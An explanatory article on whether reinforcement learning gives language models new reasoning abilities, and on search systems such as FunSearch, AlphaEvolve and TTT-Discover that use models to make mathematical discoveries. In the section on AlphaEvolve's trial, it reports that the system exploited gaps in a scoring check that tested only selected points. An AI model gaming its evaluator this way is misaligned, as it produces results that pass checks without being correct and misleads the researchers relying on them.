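advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. GRPO also limits how far one batch can shift a token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. For R1-Zero, the researchers replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could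 change a lot over the whole run.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.732 and each failure has an advantage of −0.577. If all 8 attempts had failed or all had succeeded, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the group.

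Now suppose the model has a bad habit, such as an invalid shortcut, that appears in 1 of the 2 successes and 5 of the 6 failures. The advantages of the attempts that contain it add up to

1.732 − 5 × 0.577 = −1.15,

so training makes the habit less likely. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the general rule. If n of G attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure has −√(n/(G − n)). For a feature that appears in a successes and b failures, the total is

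a × √((G − n)/n) − b × √(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × (a/n − b/(G − n)).

The square root on the right is positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is the feature's share among successes minus its share among failures. Here the difference is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33.

The alternative is rejection fine-tuning, in which the model is trained only on its own successful attempts, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their number-puzzle model. In this example, the training data would consist of two attempts, one of which contains the invalid shortcut. The model would learn to use the shortcut about half the time, down from six times in eight, but nothing in the data would identify it as a mistake.

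Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that, with unlimited samples and tiny updates, copying successes pushes the weights in the same direction as RL. The two methods diverge when the groups of attempts are small and the model goes through many rounds of training. GRPO also doesn't identify which step caused a failure, so it makes a sound step less likely if that step appears mostly in failed attempts.

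### Counting the problems a model can solve

The dispute over new abilities depends largely on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Drawing only k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead draw a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), averaged over the problems,

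where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 8 attempts at a problem are correct, its pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

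RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average for a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL model can solve only one. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a 7-billion-parameter model as its training went on.

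| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pattern has exceptions. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six RL methods, all six slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, an easier benchmark (96.4–97.4% against 96.2%). GRPO fell below the base model only with longer training.

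Lucky guesses could also inflate the base model's score. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the traces for the hardest ones left. They found at least one sound trace for five of the six problems they could judge. However, one trace they print as correct uses the right method but gives 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. It reaches the right answer only because the two errors cancel, which shows how lenient "solved at least once" can be as a standard. The programming results show the same trend and are more reliable, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test.

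Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the AIME, one RL model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, RL gained one problem and lost four. The base model also gave the RL model's traces a high probability, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RL had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. By contrast, a model that imitated R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves if the traces contain something the model lacks, as Mendes and colleagues' expanded expert solutions did.

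The 450 steps in the table used about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether RL on a larger scale would overtake the base model.

### Longer training

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) can extend what a base model can do comes from *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues. Their method uses many more training steps, a broad mix of tasks and a reference copy of the model that they periodically replace, as DeepSeek did. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, *ProRL* found that after prolonged RL the model could solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling.

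Few teams have tested this directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a comparison on 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20. After ordinary RL, the model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The team then cancelled a planned longer run, reasoning that more RL would only sharpen the model further. That may have been a sensible way to save money, but the longer run was the experiment most likely to show otherwise. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that the ProRL method remains untested in that setting.

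Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied a later model in this line, ProRL v2, along with 19 other published RL models. All 20 started from models that already wrote long reasoning traces. Yang split each model's gain into three parts:

- finishing, or answering before the token limit;
- reliability, or being right more often once finished;
- reach, or solving problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

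When the base models often ran out of tokens, most of the gain from reinforcement learning (RL) came from finishing more answers within the limit. This explained all of ProRL v2's gain on physics at its training limit of 8,000 tokens. Base models could often make up the difference when given more tokens. On the problems where RL had helped at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the base models scored 44% and the RL models 68% at that limit, but the base models scored 80% at 64,000. When the base model already had enough tokens, RL mainly made it more reliable.

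Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and only about five of these successes held up on resampling or a closer reading. This is strong evidence about physics and mathematics, but it doesn't cover the wider range of tasks on which ProRL trains. The main physics set also included only problems that a similar base model could sometimes solve, which limited how much reach could be observed. A second set without that filter gave a similar result.

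### Changing 4% of the tokens

If RL mostly changes how a model uses what it already has, the changes may be visible in its text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for them by generating text with both Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL-trained version. At each position, a program compared the next tokens that the two models ranked most likely. If these matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they differed, as they did for about 4% of tokens, the program used the RL model's choice. The researchers tested this method and several simpler changes on 120 AIME problems.

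| Method | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite wherever the two differ | 14.74% |
| Base model with the RL model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.44% |
| RL model | 19.32% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% |

The tokens borrowed from the RL model recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL ((18.44 − 10.00) ÷ (19.32 − 10.00)). The RL model's usual opening word alone recovered 35%. But 4% of a typical answer is about 250 tokens, and each one changes the text that the base model continues from. Answers written this way were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

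In successful answers to problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". Timing evidently mattered more than the words themselves. In one answer, the RL model wrote "Wait" just after a total, then checked for double counting. When a rule inserted "Wait" after every formula that led into a new heading, accuracy fell by more than half.

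Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling, which makes the base model favour whole answers to which it already assigns a high probability. This brought no consistent gain on the AIME, so RL had changed some of the model's preferences rather than only strengthening existing ones. These changes usually occurred at points where the base model could easily have continued with something less useful.

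The experiment also complicates the evidence from pass@k. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.64% of the problems and the RL model 61.40%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. When the two models wrote solutions together, they solved 67.50%, significantly more than the RL model alone, though the lead over the base model could be chance. The RL model's choices were therefore useful in a way that its own results at 256 attempts didn't show, probably because RL had also made its answers less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove RL created solutions the base model could never have written.

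### Experiments with known ingredients

When a model is trained on trillions of tokens, nobody can check whether a method that seems new was already in its training text. In 2026 several groups avoided this problem by creating small artificial environments in which they controlled what the model was trained on.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, at University College London, made up a language of 20 symbols with rules for replacing a symbol with a string of others. They pretrained a small model from scratch on random chains of single replacements, in both directions. They then gave it long strings and rewarded it for reducing each to the right single symbol. Each solution had to fit within 256 tokens. The problems came in five levels, and at higher levels, solutions that made one replacement at a time increasingly exceeded that limit.

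Before RL, the model rarely succeeded on the harder levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level:

| Attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the top two levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the first three levels. It did this by building shortcuts. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The trained model learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. The model kept reusing the shortcuts it had found.

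The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so a model could also earn it with an invalid shortcut. A model trained by rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. RL produced more valid shortcuts and far fewer invalid ones, as the calculation with successes and failures would suggest.

The shortcuts also depended on pretraining, and appeared reliably only if the pretraining data contained many reductions in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues scattered the same number of reductions among other steps, far fewer shortcuts developed.

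The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They disguised the symbols and taught the model to remove one gate at a time. It then rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, correctly simplifying "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits. But in 11 chances, it never simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X, which is a different kind of simplification.

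These results count against the view that RL only selects complete solutions the base model already produces. But the token limit makes them look more dramatic than they are. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time, and Yang would then count much of the improvement as finishing. Each shortcut also follows from the known rules by routine steps, so it is not a new insight in the sense used here, although mathematicians turn long derivations into reusable lemmas in much the same way.

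*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports that no new methods emerged during RL. Its problems used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around after 10, with a shuffled symbol for each number. In evaluation problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number and find the result. In inversion problems, it had to work out the starting number from the result. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on short problems, demonstrating how to work forward, backward or both ways, and then applied RL on longer problems.

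| Methods shown before RL | Inversion, before and after RL | Evaluation, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 38.9% → 96.0% | 11.9% → 11.6% |
| Forward only | 10.7% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 99.3% |
| Both | 27.1% → 94.1% | 64.3% → 97.1% |

A model that had seen both methods quickly learned which one suited each type of problem. A model that had seen only one got better at using it or was already excellent, but didn't discover the other. The scores that never changed are close to the 9% expected from guessing among 11 symbols, so many of the rewarded attempts were probably lucky, and rewarding them would teach the model little about how to solve the problem.

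The same study tested whether RL could teach a model to chain problems together. If the model had seen examples of two-part problems, RL could extend its ability to problems with three, four or five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve the individual parts.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a different result. They trained models from three families on single operations in four artificial systems, including one based on a Rubik's cube, and tested them on sequences of two to five operations. They explain the result by how success rates multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If RL raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time (0.7^5). This makes a problem that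 looked impossible practical, even though no single step is new.

Among problems that the base models had failed 128 times, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight after reinforcement learning, with an average success rate of about 60%. Some models also lost skills they had mastered, because training maximises the average reward even if a particular skill gets worse.

The two studies may differ because their models started with different abilities. Any model trained on ordinary arithmetic has encountered several operations carried out in a row, but a small model that had just learned to solve the puzzles one at a time may not have encountered an artificial format in which the answer to one puzzle is passed into the next.

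### When a base model "cannot" solve a problem

Many claims that RL enabled a model to solve problems its base model could not are based on fairly few failed attempts. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) found that RL raised the share of chip-design problems a model could solve in ten attempts from 78.2% to 84.0%. It describes problems a model fails ten times as ones that more attempts would not solve, but a model with a 5% success rate on a problem will fail ten times in a row 60% of the time. *KARL* (2026), which studies models that search collections of documents, similarly treats 16 failures as showing that a problem is beyond a model's ability. The table shows the highest success rate at which a model would still have a one-in-twenty chance of failing that many times in a row.

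| Failures in a row | Possible success rate | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | Yang |
| 10 | 26% | Chip design |
| 16 | 17% | *KARL* |
| 128 | 2.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | Abdulsalam and colleagues |

In the five-step example, a base model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Wang and colleagues could therefore count solving the problem as a new ability while Yue and colleagues counted it as an old one, even if they agreed about what the model did. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

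How close a task is to a model's existing abilities matters more than how the task is labeled. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on finding a path through a branching network. When the network had ten branches of ten points each, the base model never succeeded, and none of the methods improved it, even though the researchers ran two of them about five times longer than the others. With three branches of three points each, the base model succeeded about 20% of the time, and all four methods taught it the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary RL gets no signal from the problems that most need a new approach. A curriculum is meant to supply that signal by starting with easier problems.

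The London experiment had this kind of curriculum, since 60% of its training problems came from the easiest level. The model could find a shortcut there, get a reward for it and later use it on problems it had never solved. The length of training mattered too. If training had stopped after 5,000 rounds, the model would have shown little improvement beyond single steps. Rounds aren't comparable between experiments, but many of the studies that found only selection ran for at most about a thousand training steps. More training would not have helped the models that knew only one method of arithmetic unless they sometimes produced part of the other method.

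The same reasoning applies to AlphaGo Zero. Its random starting network could in principle have played any legal game, including the brilliant ones it played later. By a loose enough standard, then, training only selected from what was already there, but no one could have found those games by sampling from the starting network. Yue and colleagues think language is different because there are far more possible texts than Go games, and because a pretrained model keeps its search close to what people write. Without self-play to set the difficulty, someone also has to supply a language model with problems that are hard for it but that it can sometimes solve.

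## Search in which a language model proposes the candidates

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. Developers can also leave the weights alone and use the model in an evolutionary search, where it replaces random changes. The model receives some of the best candidates so far and writes a new one, a program scores it, and the high scorers become starting points for later rounds. In the Game of 24, for example, randomly changing one operator in 8 × 7 − 8 − 4 = 44 has a one-in-nine chance of reaching 24. A model trained on a lot of arithmetic can calculate that 8 × 7 is 32 more than 24 and that 8 × 4 = 32, and so change the last minus sign to a multiplication sign.

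### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presents Google DeepMind's FunSearch as the first system to make a discovery on an established open problem with a language model. The problem can be illustrated with the card game SET, which has 81 cards, each with four features that can take three values. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and nobody knows how large a cap set can get. The largest known before FunSearch had 496 cards.

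The researchers wrote most of the program. It gives every card a priority, goes through the cards from highest to lowest, and keeps each one that doesn't complete a set with two cards it has already kept. FunSearch evolved only the priority function, which at first returned 0 for every card. Each prompt showed the model two earlier versions of this function, with the worse one first, and ended with the heading of a third version for the model to complete. This makes good use of training by imitation, because a better program is the natural continuation of a series of improving ones.

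The model, Codey, had learned from a large body of code, but the researchers did not train it on the problem. After about a million samples, FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of size 512. Only 4 of 140 runs achieved this.

Because the results were short programs instead of long lists of numbers, people could learn from them. In a related search, the researchers noticed that one of FunSearch's programs treated certain groups of features alike. They restricted the next search to solutions with that symmetry, which made that search small enough to handle larger cases. For a large number of features n, the biggest cap sets have about Cⁿ cards, and this work raised the proven minimum for C from 2.2180 to 2.2202. That was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the proven maximum is still 2.756.

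### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's 2025 successor, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It also uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the system's cycle with a program that trains a network to recognise images.

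1. **Database.** AlphaEvolve picks a parent program to improve, along with other programs that did well. In the example, the parent labels 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier program 79.6%.
2. **Prompt.** It puts both programs and their scores into a prompt and asks for an improvement. The user can add equations, advice or research papers.
3. **Proposed change.** The language model explains its idea and writes the change as blocks of code to find and replace. Here it doubles the network from three blocks of layers to six and adds a penalty on large weights.
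4. **Evaluation.** AlphaEvolve applies the change and runs the new program through scoring code that the user has supplied. Easy tests come first, so that bad programs drop out cheaply.
5. **Selection.** The new program goes into the database with its score and may become a parent in a later cycle. The database keeps several separate populations and different kinds of good program, so the search doesn't descend entirely from one early leader.

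The third step used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote many proposals quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The scoring code protects the search from their mistakes, because a wrong suggestion gets a low score even if it is stated confidently.

### What AlphaEvolve found

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, and applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Unlike some older methods that also take fewer than 49, AlphaEvolve's can be applied to larger matrices by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying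 it five times takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods. It started from a standard program. The improved program included 15 successive changes, among them random noise to help it explore and a penalty that pushed the numbers toward whole or half values, so that rounding would give an exact method. AlphaEvolve improved the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix.

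Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics that ask for an object with some property, such as a tight packing of shapes. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. Some of the matched results are probably already the best possible. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around a central one of the same size, all touching it, which was one more than the previous record. At Google, it found a way of multiplying matrices on the company's chips that cut the training time of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1%. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, AlphaEvolve later found certain extreme networks with up to 163 nodes, where earlier computer searches had reached 10.

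*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of where the method works, because it describes a larger trial of AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems, and reports the failures along with the successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several. The researchers usually had it evolve search programs, each with a fixed time to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model could then start a fast program that tried millions of objects.

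In one case, AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, another Google system, proved a formula for the size of these sets, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that a computer could check. The proof in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves. The four-dimensional construction was very close to one in a published paper. The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the language model's training data could have included it.

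AlphaEvolve generally did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. On one problem, the researchers wanted the smallest subset with a certain property in a grid of q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about q log q points. When they told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, but not how to do it, it immediately did much better and eventually reached that number. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about a million points instead of 94,000. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) similarly describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

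Part of that work is closing loopholes. When Georgiev and colleagues checked only selected points to test whether a function was positive, AlphaEvolve could exploit the gaps between them. They conclude that it excels at finding results "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to work out, because that meant hitting on the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The best constructions still count as new insights in the modest sense used here, since nobody had recorded them and no routine procedure led to them, but none required a new concept.

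### Taking the system apart

FunSearch's developers removed its parts one at a time to test how much each contributed. The task was to build a 3,003-element object that mathematicians use to make large cap sets. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports five runs of each version.

| Version | Runs that found the complete object |
|---|---|
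| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (the same starting prompt every time) | 0 of 5 |
| Model writes the whole method, not just the priority function | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, a weaker language model | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes to the code, no language model | 0 of 5 |

With so few runs, the difference between two successes and none could be luck, so the sizes of the incomplete objects are more informative. Among the versions that kept Codey, those without evolution or the human-written framework did worst. StarCoder did only slightly worse than Codey, and its best results would still have improved the known bound on cap sets.

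The runs with random changes show most directly what a model trained on human code adds. A successful run of FunSearch took about two million programs. The random version generated more than 50 million and levelled off at least 240 elements short. On this task, the language model therefore cut the number of programs needed by a factor of more than 25, and perhaps far more, because the random version might never have succeeded. The saving in computation is smaller, since a call to a language model takes much more computation than a random edit. The random version also had help that FunSearch did not, because the researchers chose its list of possible changes so that it could reproduce FunSearch's best programs, and they kept finding operations they had left out.

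Even so, random changes did better than the researchers had expected. People had already narrowed the search by writing the framework, and selection narrowed it further. The language model also narrowed it by proposing code that runs and resembles what a programmer might write.

This preference can be useful. In a smaller version of the task, fewer than 1% of the complete objects are symmetric, yet all three of FunSearch's successful runs found a symmetric one. If each run had picked a complete object at random, the chance of that would be below one in a million. Symmetric objects have short descriptions, and people tend to write short, regular code. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when it chooses parents, so the model isn't the only possible cause. A preference for tidy code would hinder the search if the best solution were irregular. AlphaEvolve's developers suspect this too, and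 for such problems they prefer to evolve programs that search for a solution, because these can be tidy even if the solution is not.

Novikov and colleagues ran similar tests on AlphaEvolve. Performance dropped clearly when they removed evolution, took the background information out of the prompt, or used only a small model. But the strongest model is not always the best choice. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on a fairly easy problem. It cost 15 to 30 times less per token, so it was still cheaper overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed in a cheap model sometimes did better than runs with only strong models, perhaps because the cheap model's ideas, though worse, added variety.

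### AlphaProof and the missing partial credit

All these searches depend on a score that rises as candidates improve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote in 2023 that proving theorems was beyond FunSearch because a proof is either valid or not, and it was unclear how to score one that was nearly right.

AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) present in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, deals with this by learning from many other problems. It works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean has the role that the rules of Go had for AlphaGo Zero, and a complete proof counts as a win. Without an opponent to set the difficulty, the developers needed a very large supply of problems. They used a program to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, which produced 80 million statements,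 according to Nature Asia (2025). A mistranslated problem can still be useful, because Lean can check a proof of the resulting statement.

AlphaProof then trains by reinforcement learning on these statements. For the hardest problems, it continues training after it receives the problem. A language model writes variants of the problem, and AlphaProof tries to prove them and learns from the ones it proves. A problem about all polynomials might have variants about quadratics or about polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Hubert and colleagues used millions of variants for a single problem. AlphaProof can learn from easier variants even while every attempt at the original fails, which gives it a better chance of proving the original later.

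AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result equivalent to a silver medal, according to Nature Asia. Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof has difficulty with some other kinds of hard problems. General-purpose models have since proved much harder theorems.

### Training the model on one problem

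FunSearch and AlphaEvolve store what they learn in databases, while their language models start every call with the same weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a student who can never absorb the ideas behind an assignment. The paper's system, TTT-Discover, trains the model during the search. It works on one problem for 50 rounds, making 512 attempts in each round and then updating the weights, for a total of 25,600 attempts. A run with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, costs about $500.

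Ordinary RL would be a poor fit because it raises the average reward, while a researcher who wants a record needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt an advantage of roughly

e^(β × its reward) ÷ (the average of e^(β × reward) over the group) − 1,

where a larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempt. Suppose three attempts earn 1, 4 and 5. Measured against their average of 3.33, the attempt that earned 4 has a positive advantage, and training would encourage it. With the formula above and β = 1, the three advantages are −0.96, −0.20 and +1.16, so training encourages only the best attempt. The system adjusts β as it goes, because a fixed value worked badly.

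TTT-Discover also starts new attempts from earlier solutions. It chooses among them with nearly the same formula that AlphaGo Zero used to choose moves, except that Q is the best result, rather than the average result, found from a starting point.

The researchers tested these parts separately on a competition to write fast code for an operation used in predicting protein structures. Every version made the same number of attempts, and a lower time is better.

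| Version | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| Independent attempts, no training | 5,352 |
| Training only | 5,274 |
| Reuse of earlier solutions only | 2,061 |
| Reuse, with training on the average reward | 1,986 |
| Reuse, with training that favours the best attempt | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference. Training helped very little when every attempt began from scratch, but when attempts built on earlier solutions, it cut the time by a further 42%, enough to beat the human record. Each figure comes from one run, so small differences, such as that between 2,061 and 1,986, may be noise.

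Which parts matter most can change with the problem. In 1955 Paul Erdős asked how evenly the differences between two groups of numbers can be spread, and a smaller bound is a better answer. The best human result was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve improved it to 0.380924. The 25,600 independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b, with no evolution and no training, reached 0.380906. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, reached only 0.380965 with gpt-oss-120b, though its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish. A newer model thus did better with repeated sampling alone than an older one did with evolution. However, each attempt was a program that could itself search for ten minutes, so the model did not get this result without search.

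TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on one inequality and did not beat the best human code for another operation. It also needs a score with many levels, so a problem whose answers are only right or wrong would require something like AlphaProof's variants. A better score may not mean a better result. TTT-Discover improved the score on the standard measure for removing noise from gene activity data, but Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the work, warned that such gains may not lead to new biological insight.

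Other groups are improving searches that leave the model's weights fixed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets, it also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine.

### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are fractions. If two points on the curve have fractions as coordinates, the line through them usually meets the curve at a third such point. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of starting points needed to produce all the others in this way. Curves of high rank are very hard to find. The record rose from 28 to 29 in 2024, after eighteen years without improvement.

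Epoch AI made finding an elliptic curve of rank 30 one of its test problems for AI. In *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, it hoped that an AI would solve the problem "because of a useful new idea". On 20 August 2026 a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard, followed three days later by one of rank at least 31. The credit went to an internal version of Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. In *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* (2026), Manon Bischoff contrasts the days this took with the years mathematicians had spent. By November the record was a curve of rank at least 32.

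A computer can easily check such a record. The entry for the rank-31 curve, the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302*, lists 31 points and gives an equation whose largest coefficient has 99 digits. A computer can confirm that the points lie on the curve and that none can be generated from the others. This ease of checking makes the problem well suited to search. Three new records in about three months was remarkably fast progress.

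But Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that the AI-assisted searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The searches took his approach further than people had, much as Georgiev and colleagues would have predicted, but they did not produce the new idea that Epoch AI had hoped for.

Mathematicians also want to know whether ranks have an upper limit. A search that scores one curve at a time cannot settle this. A curve of rank 32 shows only that any limit must be at least 32, and later records will only raise that minimum. Settling the question requires a proof either that there are curves with ranks above any chosen number, or that no curve's rank exceeds some fixed number.

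## The mathematical discoveries of 2026 and where their ideas came from

In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that this did not necessarily mean they could do research, because olympiad problems have known answers. Between May and October 2026, models helped settle four well-known open questions. Each result refuted a long-standing conjecture or assumption, whereas AlphaEvolve and the elliptic-curve searches had mostly improved existing records.

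### Points at distance one

The first question asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until some longer distance became 1. In a grid of whole numbers, the number of neighbours at distance √m depends on the prime factors of m:

| m | Prime factors | Neighbours at distance √m | √m |
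|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 | 8.1 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | 33.2 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 | 179.0 |

Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours but requires a much larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

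Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of larger number systems, called number fields, and projected the resulting high-dimensional grids onto the plane. In a larger field, a single prime can split into more factors, so the same prime supplies more neighbours. If f measures the size of the field, the points and the neighbours per point grow roughly as A^f and B^f, which gives

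neighbours per point = (number of points)^(log B ÷ log A).

That is a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős's conjecture rules out. Keeping B above 1 is difficult because larger fields can also spread their points out. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to construct infinite towers of fields in which this spread stays limited.

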